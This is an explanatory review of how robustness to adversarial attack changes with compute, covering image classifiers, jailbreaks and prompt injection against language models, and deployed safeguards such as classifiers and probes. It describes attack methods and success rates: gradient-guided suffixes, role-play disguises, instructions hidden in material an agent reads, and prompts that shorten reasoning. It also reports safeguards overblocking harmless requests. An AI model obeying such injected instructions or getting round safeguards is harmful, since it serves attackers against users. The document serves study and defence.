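Three colleagues are a very small sample. The attack also targeted the classifier, not the people, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them. A 2024 lecture by Stanislav Fort gives the basic finding some support. He showed the audience two pictures altered within the usual limit, and most people saw a road where there had been a house, and a mountain where there had been sea.

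### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robustness rarely say how much ordinary accuracy a robust classifier gives up. *VanillaBench* worked this out for 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench. It compared each with the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset, and, where possible, with an ordinary classifier of the same design. Average losses in percentage points were:

| Dataset and limit on the attacker | Robust classifiers | Loss against the best ordinary classifier | Loss against the same design |
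|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel value | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel value | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images, because the best ordinary classifiers often have newer designs or more training data. It covers only the 90 of 186 classifiers that had an exact match. On ImageNet, the ordinary classifiers in this comparison used older training methods, so the true reduction there may be larger.

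The ten most robust classifiers in the top row average 93.7% on ordinary pictures, compared with 87.5% for all 98. Larger networks and more data seem to improve both kinds of accuracy, but *VanillaBench* found no robust classifier that matched the best ordinary one. This gap in accuracy can matter a great deal to users. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier gets 0.5% of pictures wrong and the best robust one gets 6.3% wrong, nearly 13 times as many.

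### Attempts to improve the curve

One way to get more robustness from the same compute is to make adversarial training more efficient. Ten attack steps account for about three-quarters of the computation in each training iteration, so "fast" methods usually take only one. But training can then suddenly collapse, leaving a network that resists the one-step attack but fails against stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a method that had collapsed in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and the networks scored 50.44% under a strong attack, compared with 50.51% for a multi-step method.

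By Bartoldson and colleagues' accounting, going from ten steps to one would cut the compute per iteration by about two-thirds. If the method worked as well on the largest networks, which the experiment did not test, this would triple the effective compute but add only about one point to the record.

Larger gains may require changing what the networks learn. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how wide a range of pictures a network classifies as, for example, a cat. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as a cat with more than 90% confidence, then repeated this many times and counted the independent directions in which the results varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the results varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of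 one category vary in only about 10 to 20.

This would explain why attacks need to change a picture so little. If the region that a network classifies as "cat" extends in almost every direction, it passes close to every picture of a dog or a truck. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random picture to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region grew from a few dimensions to all 3,072.

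Across 18 networks, those with narrower regions were more robust, but even the most robust had regions far wider than the range of real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires narrower regions. The correlation is consistent with this but doesn't show that narrowing the regions would be enough. They also tested CLIP, which was trained at scale without adversarial training. Its regions filled nearly all the available dimensions, and the region for a caption of random letters was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

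### Attacks without a pixel limit

A limit of 8 steps makes attacks easy to compare, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. They can recolour a picture or cover part of it, as long as people still recognise the object. *SCOOTER* (2025) focuses on these unrestricted attacks, partly because adversarial training already makes limited ones much less effective. No numerical limit guarantees that an unrestricted change leaves the right answer the same, so researchers have to ask people whether it does. *SCOOTER* provides a procedure for this, which includes a test for colour blindness.

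Training against one kind of image change may not help with another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* retrained three networks on photographs, half of which had patterns of shapes laid over them. The networks learned to cope with new shapes and rotated patterns, but not with patterns in new colours. Six people shown one of the hardest patterns were more than 93% accurate even when it was most opaque.

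Reznik and colleagues compared robust classifiers with people using pictures that had no pixel limit either. They found these pictures by searching the inputs of an image generator instead of altering a photograph. They point out that adversarial training directly controls a classifier's answers only close to its training pictures. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether resistance to small changes carries over to large ones that leave the correct label the same. Neither scaling law covers such changes, so a classifier could reach the 90% ceiling and still be easy to fool in other ways.

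### From small pictures to general systems

The slow growth on CIFAR-10 may not be typical even of image classifiers. Reznik and colleagues list four robust ImageNet classifiers, tested with a limit of 4 steps. The smallest, with 44.5 million parameters, has a robust accuracy of 42.2%, and one with 197 million reaches 62.3%. That is a gain of 20 points for about four times the size, but the larger model also has a different design and was trained for longer, so the gain can't be attributed to size alone.

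Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if researchers can't make a classifier robust on a task as simple as CIFAR-10, making large general models robust may be impractical or impossible. The task favours the defender in some ways, since it has only ten possible answers and the attacker must keep to a known limit. But tiny pictures are also easy to spoil because they contain so little information. And although adversarial training takes a lot of compute, developers need not use it throughout a large model's training. They can add it afterwards with little compute, as with the robust version of CLIP.

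The numbers don't transfer to language models, whose attackers face no such limit, so there is no reason to expect the same exponent or a 90% ceiling. The importance of training data is more likely to carry over. On CIFAR-10, researchers who improved the training images and matched the network's size to them gained far more robustness than the 2023 formula predicted from extra compute.

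## How robustness changes with size, training and reasoning time in language models

Some developers release families of language models that differ mainly in size and have had no safety training. Researchers can use these families to test how size affects robustness in the absence of adversarial training, which the two compute studies of image classifiers could not show. Howe and colleagues used one such family, Pythia, whose ten models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. They also tested Qwen2.5, a more capable family from Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

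### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers that choose between two answers, so that it was easy to tell whether an attack had worked. The models had to decide whether an email was spam, whether a film review was favourable, which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. The attacker could add a string of 10 or 25 tokens to the text. The strongest attack used the gradient, as attacks on images do, to choose which token to change next.

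Three of the tasks show how much the effect of size varied among the Pythia models:

| Task | Ordinary accuracy, smallest and largest model | Attack success rate as size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86% and 96% | Falls from nearly 100% to under 20% |
| Spam | 98% and 99% | Falls overall, but is higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| Word length | 88% and 96% | No clear change |

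Whether the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance closes with size depends on the task, even within one family of models and under one type of attack. On film reviews, the smallest model gets almost no attacked reviews right and the largest gets more than 76% right, as believers in scale would predict. On word length, ordinary accuracy rises by eight points with size, but the larger models are no harder to fool, so the gap grows slightly.

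Size mattered less in Qwen2.5, giving some protection on the film review and harmlessness tasks but none on spam. Howe and colleagues point to the narrower range of model sizes, and suspect that Qwen's enormous training set, much of it written by larger models, also played a part.

Chance also had a large effect on robustness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report on the Pythia experiments, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) found that it could outweigh a doubling of model size, and sometimes a tenfold increase. Near-identical copies of each model, taken at different points in the last 3% of its original training, differed widely in robustness. Their explanation is that training can end in many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, only some of which resist attack.

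These results don't support the claim that ordinary training makes a model robust once it is large enough. Larger models were more robust on some tasks, but not reliably, and the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

### Comparing models that companies have released

Size did help consistently in one experiment, in which Howe and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests and the larger versions refused more reliably. But Alibaba had given these versions safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety training example. Howe and colleagues think this explains the trend, so the result is stronger evidence that scale makes defences more effective than that it replaces them.

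Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret, because each company trains its models differently. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 250 prompts each. Larger models tended to be safer (the correlation between size and attack success was −0.64), but a correlation at least this strong would appear about one time in eight if size made no difference. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but seven models are too few to show that either, because even a real effect would go undetected unless the correlation reached about 0.79.

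Two of the models had 7 billion parameters, but Mistral's gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 62% of the prompts and Qwen's to 29%. The two companies' training methods presumably account for much of that difference, and a plot of size against attack success can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

The grading method also changed the results. The measured success rate of attacks against Llama-3.1-8B was 41% with a simple rule that searched for standard refusal phrases, but 18% with an AI judge. The rule missed dozens of refusals because they contained curly apostrophes. Nobody has yet properly checked the AI judge against human graders, so its figures may be wrong too.

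A better experiment keeps the model's size fixed and changes its training. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The attacker disguised each harmful request with stock techniques, such as role-play, and had ten tries.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Attack success rate |
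|---|---|
| Before any training as an assistant | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 50% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 90% |

The last two training stages undid most of the protection the model had gained from example answers. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers may have made careful refusals a lower priority. Developers normally release the version from the final stage. This is slight evidence against the hope that commercial pressure will make AI robust, since a company can unintentionally weaken its product's defences as it keeps improving the product.

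Researchers also cannot correct for safety training by treating it as a single quantity, because it can make a model more robust to one attack and less robust to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. The extra training lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 75% for an attacker model that kept rewriting the request, but raised it from 36% to 67% for a gradient-guided attack. The extra training had used attacks in natural language, whereas the gradient-guided attack produces strings that no person would write.

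### What size adds to adversarial training

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues added 200 newly attacked texts to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 texts from this pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unattacked texts usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classifiers.

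Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they used more compute in total because each round took so much more. If experts have to write the attacks by hand, examples are scarce and a large model makes much better use of them. Saving compute matters more when a program can easily generate attacks, which favors a small model.

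Where larger models started out more robust, they kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it. They generalised somewhat better, however. After training on attack strings placed at the end of a text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through. The smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attacker put the string at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. These tests moved a ten-token string, whereas an attacker who can write anything has many more ways to depart from the training examples.

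In their 2024 report, Howe and colleagues found that training on random strings protected only the larger models against the gradient-guided attack, but in the final study the smaller models gained more. The attack's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%. The researchers suspect that small models learn a crude rule, such as treating odd endings as a sign of attack, which helps a model that had almost no defence but adds little to a better-defended one.

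Reward models are a practical case, because the chatbot in training acts as an attacker. It receives high scores for answers that the reward model likes, including bad answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Adversarial training can make these errors harder to exploit. For *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, researchers let an attacker edit a bad answer in up to 512 steps until it outscored a good one, and measured the effect of training a 3-billion-parameter reward model on several kinds of attack together:

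| Attack on the reward model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits, such as typing errors and deleted words | 93% | 63% |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95% | 65% |
| Swaps for words that fit the context | 99% | 97% |
| Raising a good answer's score with an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Even against context-based swaps, the average number of steps the attacker needed rose from 49 to 83. But training against one kind of change often gave little protection against another, and nothing made the models fully robust. The gains still carried over to chatbots. An AI judge preferred answers from a chatbot trained with the more robust reward model 46% of the time and the other chatbot's answers 43% of the time, with the rest tied.

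Howe and colleagues' results support the claim that scale makes dedicated work more effective, if "effective" means that a model learns more from each attack. But smaller models gain more robustness per unit of computing power. The reward models in the table were all the same size, so their results show only that dedicated work helps.

### When both sides spend more

Attackers also benefit from computing power. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly as they spent more on an attack, roughly following

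p / (1 − p) = c · Kᵃ

where p is the attack success rate, K is the attacker's compute, and c and a are constants that differ between models. The left side is the odds of success. If a is 1, for example, ten times the compute raises a 1% success rate to about 9%, and another tenfold increase raises it to about 50%. A defence that holds against today's attackers may therefore fail against the same attack with a larger budget.

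Adversarial training takes little compute and makes attacks succeed less often. In spam classification, an attack using a millionth of the model's original training compute succeeded half the time. After adversarial training using a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues worked out how much an attacker must spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lie near a straight line with slope s, which means that

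attacker's compute = k · (defender's compute)ˢ

With a slope of 1, the attacker has to double spending whenever the defender does. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every model size. With a slope of 0.8, for example, a defender who spent 1,000 times as much would force the attacker to spend only about 250 times as much. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attacker switched to an attack the model hadn't trained against.

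The height of the line also matters, and it was higher for larger models. Howe and colleagues project that if this continues, a sufficiently large model could take more compute to attack than to defend. Their comparison disadvantages the defender in one respect, because it sets the compute for training, which happens once, against the compute for attacking a single text.

Part of the rise in the lines, though, is arithmetic. Doubling a model's size roughly doubles the compute needed to run it for both attacker and defender. When the slope is below 1, this alone raises the line, even if the larger model is no harder to fool. This part of the rise can't shift the advantage from one side to the other, because it leaves the ratio of the attacker's compute to the defender's unchanged. Only the rest of the rise supports the projection, which extends a trend in simple classifiers to much larger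 models. If the projection is right, it supports the claim that scale strengthens defences, since every model in the comparison had adversarial training.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran into the same arithmetic when they measured how much compute it takes to break chat models. Their measure is the average computation per request at the point where half the attacks have succeeded. They applied it to Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes:

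| Attack | Compute, 0.5 billion parameters | Compute, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 20 trillion operations | 400 trillion | Falls from 99% to 73% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 16 trillion | 39 trillion | Falls from 99% to 97% |
| Stock disguises | 8 trillion | 23 trillion | Falls from 99% to 94% |

The gradient-guided attack's success rate fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one, which is evidence that the larger model is harder to fool. The attack also took 20 times as much compute, but this is weaker evidence because most of the increase comes from running a bigger model. Each step of the attack runs the target model more than a hundred times, and the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters.

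An attacker can avoid even that computation by preparing the attack on a small model. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, strings optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of harmful requests sent to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Attackers can also use stock disguises, which broke the 7-billion-parameter model nearly as easily as the smallest one. Even the attack that needs the most computation is practical, since a modern AI chip can do 400 trillion operations in seconds. For an attacker who can choose the method, size added very little protection here, even on top of Alibaba's safety training.

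### Longer reasoning

After training a model, a company can also give it more time to reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in writing before they answer. They varied how long the models reasoned and did no adversarial training for the tasks. The OpenAI team included Boaz Barak, who had earlier concluded that scale alone would not eliminate adversarial weakness.

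More reasoning time helped most where the rule was clear. In one test, the models had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make them give a wrong answer. In another, they answered a question from a web page that contained the attacker's instructions. As reasoning time increased, the attack success rate fell towards zero in most of these tests, although the models needed more reasoning to resist stronger attacks.

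Human testers also found o1-preview harder to break when it had more time to reason. Forty testers attacked it at five levels of reasoning time without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and about 23 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at another level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

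When an attacker model could keep rephrasing harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning time, so more reasoning gave little protection. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the task. A request for information that has both harmful and innocent uses is much harder to judge once the attacker removes any sign of bad intent, and an answer that the grader counts as harmful may not break OpenAI's policy. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply the law more carefully when given more time but can't close its loopholes.

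This explanation is plausible, but it limits what the good results can show. A developer can write an exact rule for ignoring a marked passage, but may not be able to write one for helping with chemistry or computer security, where misuse could do the most harm.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often when the model had reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it was stuck in an unproductive loop.

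In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning directly, by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B, one of the larger models, ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. It kept a secret about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any model. In the first two tests, the prompt stated exactly what the model should ignore or protect, so the pattern fits Zaremba and colleagues' explanation.

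Longer reasoning reduced robustness instead of improving it when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning. A model may consider an injected instruction or repeat a secret in its reasoning before giving a safe answer. The risk accumulates with each token, as it does with an attacker's repeated tries. If each token has at least a 0.01% chance of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of a leak is at least about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of injection tests with clean reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer.

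How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a password succeeds if it appears anywhere, including in the reasoning, but one who wants an email sent gains nothing if the model only reasons about sending it. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and colleagues note that some models use outside tools while they reason, so an attack could take effect before the final answer.

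*Get RICH or Die Scaling* hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. This would explain why reasoning time helps some models much more than others. In the paper's experiments, models that were already more robust gained more from extra reasoning, and model size did not explain the pattern. Even light training on attacked data should therefore make extra reasoning more helpful.

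Of these experiments, OpenAI's best support the hope that more computing power will make models robust without work on particular attacks. However, their results concern reasoning time, and Zaremba and colleagues say that larger training runs had given limited protection, if any. The later hypothesis supports the more modest claim that computing power improves robustness once someone has done the defensive training.

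### Stronger attackers

All these results depend on who is attacking. Panfilov and colleagues, who set language models to jailbreak one another, fitted a curve that predicts success from the difference in ability between attacker and target. They measured ability by the share of MMLU-Pro questions that a model answers correctly, written here as a for the attacker and t for the target:

gap = ln( a / (1 − a) ) − ln( t / (1 − t) )

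The gap is zero when the two are equally able and negative when the target is ahead. If p is the share of harmful requests on which the best attack works within 25 tries, the typical curve across their targets is

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Suppose the target scores 80% and the attacker 62%, about the score of the strongest attacker in the study. The gap is −0.90, and the formula predicts that the attacker will succeed on 9% of requests. With an attacker that also scores 80%, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate against the same target rises to 31%.

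The forecast that human attackers will become ineffective comes from the same formula. Panfilov and colleagues represented a human attacker with a score of 89.8%. That attacker would succeed on 64% of requests against a target that scores 80%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and less than 1% against one that scores 99%.

The last of these figures deserves little trust. The formula stretches the scale near 100%, so an improvement from 95% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%. The forecast for very capable models so depends on a few per cent of the questions on a multiple-choice test, which is also a doubtful measure of how well a person can manipulate a machine.

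Safety training complicates this study too, because the targets came from several companies and there was no public measure of how much safety training each had received. Panfilov and colleagues instead used general ability as a stand-in for the strength of a model's defences. Attackers needed a larger advantage to succeed as often against the Llama 3 family, which had stronger safeguards. The formula therefore reflects both a model's ability and the safety training that models usually receive.

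With that caution, the curve supports the claim that more capable models are harder to jailbreak, but only if the attacker's capability stays the same. When the attacker and target are equally capable, the formula predicts that 31% of jailbreaks succeed, however capable both become.

A model's general ability may also understate how well it can attack other models. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with their scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because jailbreaking a model in ordinary language resembles persuading a person. A developer could train a fairly weak model to be good at jailbreaking, and the curve would then underestimate its success. Existing specialised attackers, however, often do poorly against newer targets.

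## How hard the leading deployed models are to break, and why

A company that sells access to a language model can protect it with measures that experiments on small models leave out. It can ban suspicious users, fix weaknesses as testers report them, and add other models that detect harmful requests. Evidence about the finished products comes mainly from government testers and from system cards, the test reports that companies publish with new models.

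### Expert time to find a general jailbreak

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models released up to October 2025 and broke every system using a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information roughly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The time needed to find such a jailbreak varied widely. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

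Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and part of the difference between them arose because one company had left a known weakness unfixed. Progress was also uneven, as some very recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 is for general use, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in its place when a safeguard detects a risky topic. Mythos 5 is for vetted organisations and lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic later announced a November upgrade with the same arrangement (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

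A jailbreak technique for Fable 5 soon prompted the US government to impose export controls, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not return until around the start of July. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. This shows that Anthropic could fix a known weakness within weeks, but not how well the classifier would stop a technique it had never encountered.

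People also disagree about what counts as a break. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic rejected the claim. Anthropic's draft severity scale would score a jailbreak zero if it gives attackers nothing their existing tools don't. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero now, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A model's record on this scale therefore depends partly on what other tools can do.

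Some outside testers failed to break Fable 5.1, the September 2026 version. According to Anthropic's system card, the security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get working cyberattacks out of it. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions it produced one with the help of a weaker model. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

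These results are encouraging, but 74 hours isn't long for a product that attackers can study for months. If testers needed 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and were equally likely to succeed in any hour, they would find nothing in 74 hours almost half the time. The tests also covered cyberattacks, so the results can't be compared directly with AISI's seven hours for biology. Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

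### Prompt injection at one try and at many

Agents, which use tools and act on a user's behalf, give attackers more targets. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 leading models in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. AISI and several AI developers were among the sponsors. The models worked in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping service or a clinic with patient records, and the attackers tried to make them break the rules of the job. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. That is only about 3%, but every model broke every type of rule at least once. Attackers succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in material that the agent read, compared with 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly.

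The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one try, the attacks produced violations for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, the rate was close to 100% for most models.

The leading models now resist most of these old attacks. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, gives a success rate of 0.1% for one try and near zero for 100. Gray Swan has since built a harder benchmark from 1,804 attacks used in later competitions. Anthropic published these results in September 2026:

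| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | – | – | 24% to 53% |

The same attacks therefore succeed 50 times as often against one company's highly capable models as against another's. But this benchmark replays attacks designed for other models, and Anthropic itself warns that such fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

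A more demanding test used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains with reinforcement learning. It had practised on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts per scenario against the new ones. The test covered each model with and without probes, which are small detectors that check incoming material for injected instructions. These are the results with reasoning switched on:

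| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed collection but much worse against Shade. An attacker with 200 tries broke Fable 5.1 in nearly half the scenarios, even when the model had probes. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance and they risk detection with each try. But a criminal who sends the same email to a million agents also gets many tries.

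### Robustness that a company built on purpose

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the clearest example of what dedicated work can achieve and of its drawbacks. They are separate models that check messages to and from a chatbot and block harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained the first ones. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. They use it to generate many artificial examples, vary these so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised requests, and add many harmless texts so that the classifiers don't learn to flag everything. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. When a new threat arises, the developers can amend the constitution and generate new examples.

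The first system added 23% to the computation needed to run the chatbot and refused 0.38% of real requests. Both problems made it hard to use in a product. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both while making the system harder to break.

Their main change was to use one classifier to assess each answer together with the request that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save computation, they then added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

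In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers for each token, and the probe computes

chance of harm = σ( w · a + b )

where a is the list of internal numbers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed a, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put it at 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

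Training the probe was difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must judge an answer before it is complete. Harmful answers often begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those harmless beginnings. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the places where its scores for harm were highest. Leaving out either step let more attacks through.

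If the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of real traffic, the full classifier also reads the exchange. The system then decides by a weighted average of the two scores, before σ is applied:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes.

For each version, paid testers looked for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues called a jailbreak high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

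| System | Testers' requests | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computation (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| With a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version certainly needs less extra computation than the older design. If the rebuilt older design needed the 23% extra that Anthropic had reported for the original, the final version needs less than 1%.

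The gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few jailbreaks. At the rate for the version with a lightweight first check, 198,000 requests would have produced about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and one or none would occur by chance about half the time. The figures therefore don't show that the probe made the system harder to break. The three newer versions together had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 requests, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, which is better evidence of an improvement.

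Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and none found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. They had also found no such method for the version with a lightweight first check, but experts outside the programme later found one, with great effort and automated tools. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do in the time the prizes make worthwhile, and a government's weapons programme could spend longer.

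A jailbreak may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the older design and found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. This loss of accuracy is an unreliable protection, because it varied so much between the two attacks and because AISI's jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

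### What harmless users pay

A developer can make any classifier look robust by having it refuse more requests. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the classifiers in their main comparisons to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. Even so, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist might get far more refusals than the overall rate of 0.05% suggests.

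Safeguards block more harmless requests in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help. Anthropic's classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. Most of those users still got an answer from the older model. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive work than Fable 5 did, and Anthropic found it about as robust against an automated attacker, so better classifiers can evidently reduce this overblocking. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive work than Opus 5.

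### Safeguards or capability

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference in what users can obtain from them comes from the safeguards. In one test, the model had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. With its safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. With them on, the classifiers intervened so consistently in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when they intervene. The tests did not disguise the requests, however, so they do not measure how hard the safeguards are to evade.

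AISI also compared models under attack and found that two recent models from different companies took very different amounts of expert time to jailbreak on the same biological requests. Within a single model, jailbreaks were often much easier to find for harmful requests outside biology. This suggests that the model's general understanding wasn't what protected it, since that protection should extend to other subjects. AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

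That conclusion is probably right, but effort isn't the only difference between subjects. AISI notes that some kinds of misuse resemble fewer legitimate requests, which makes them easier to block without annoying legitimate users. This may be part of the reason models are better protected against misuse involving biological weapons.

AISI cites estimates that the best models anyone can download trail the leading closed models by only four to eight months, yet its testers broke them about as quickly as they broke the worst-defended closed models. This is partly because anyone with a copy can switch off any separate classifier and retrain the model. But protection that a user can remove so easily is separable from the model's intelligence.

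For a broader comparison, AISI used data from the 2025 competition to plot each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, against the share of attacks on it that succeeded. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). If the plot includes all 19 models from the benchmark, the usual margin of error runs from no relationship to one that explains nearly half the variation. A moderate benefit from capability could easily go undetected in these data.

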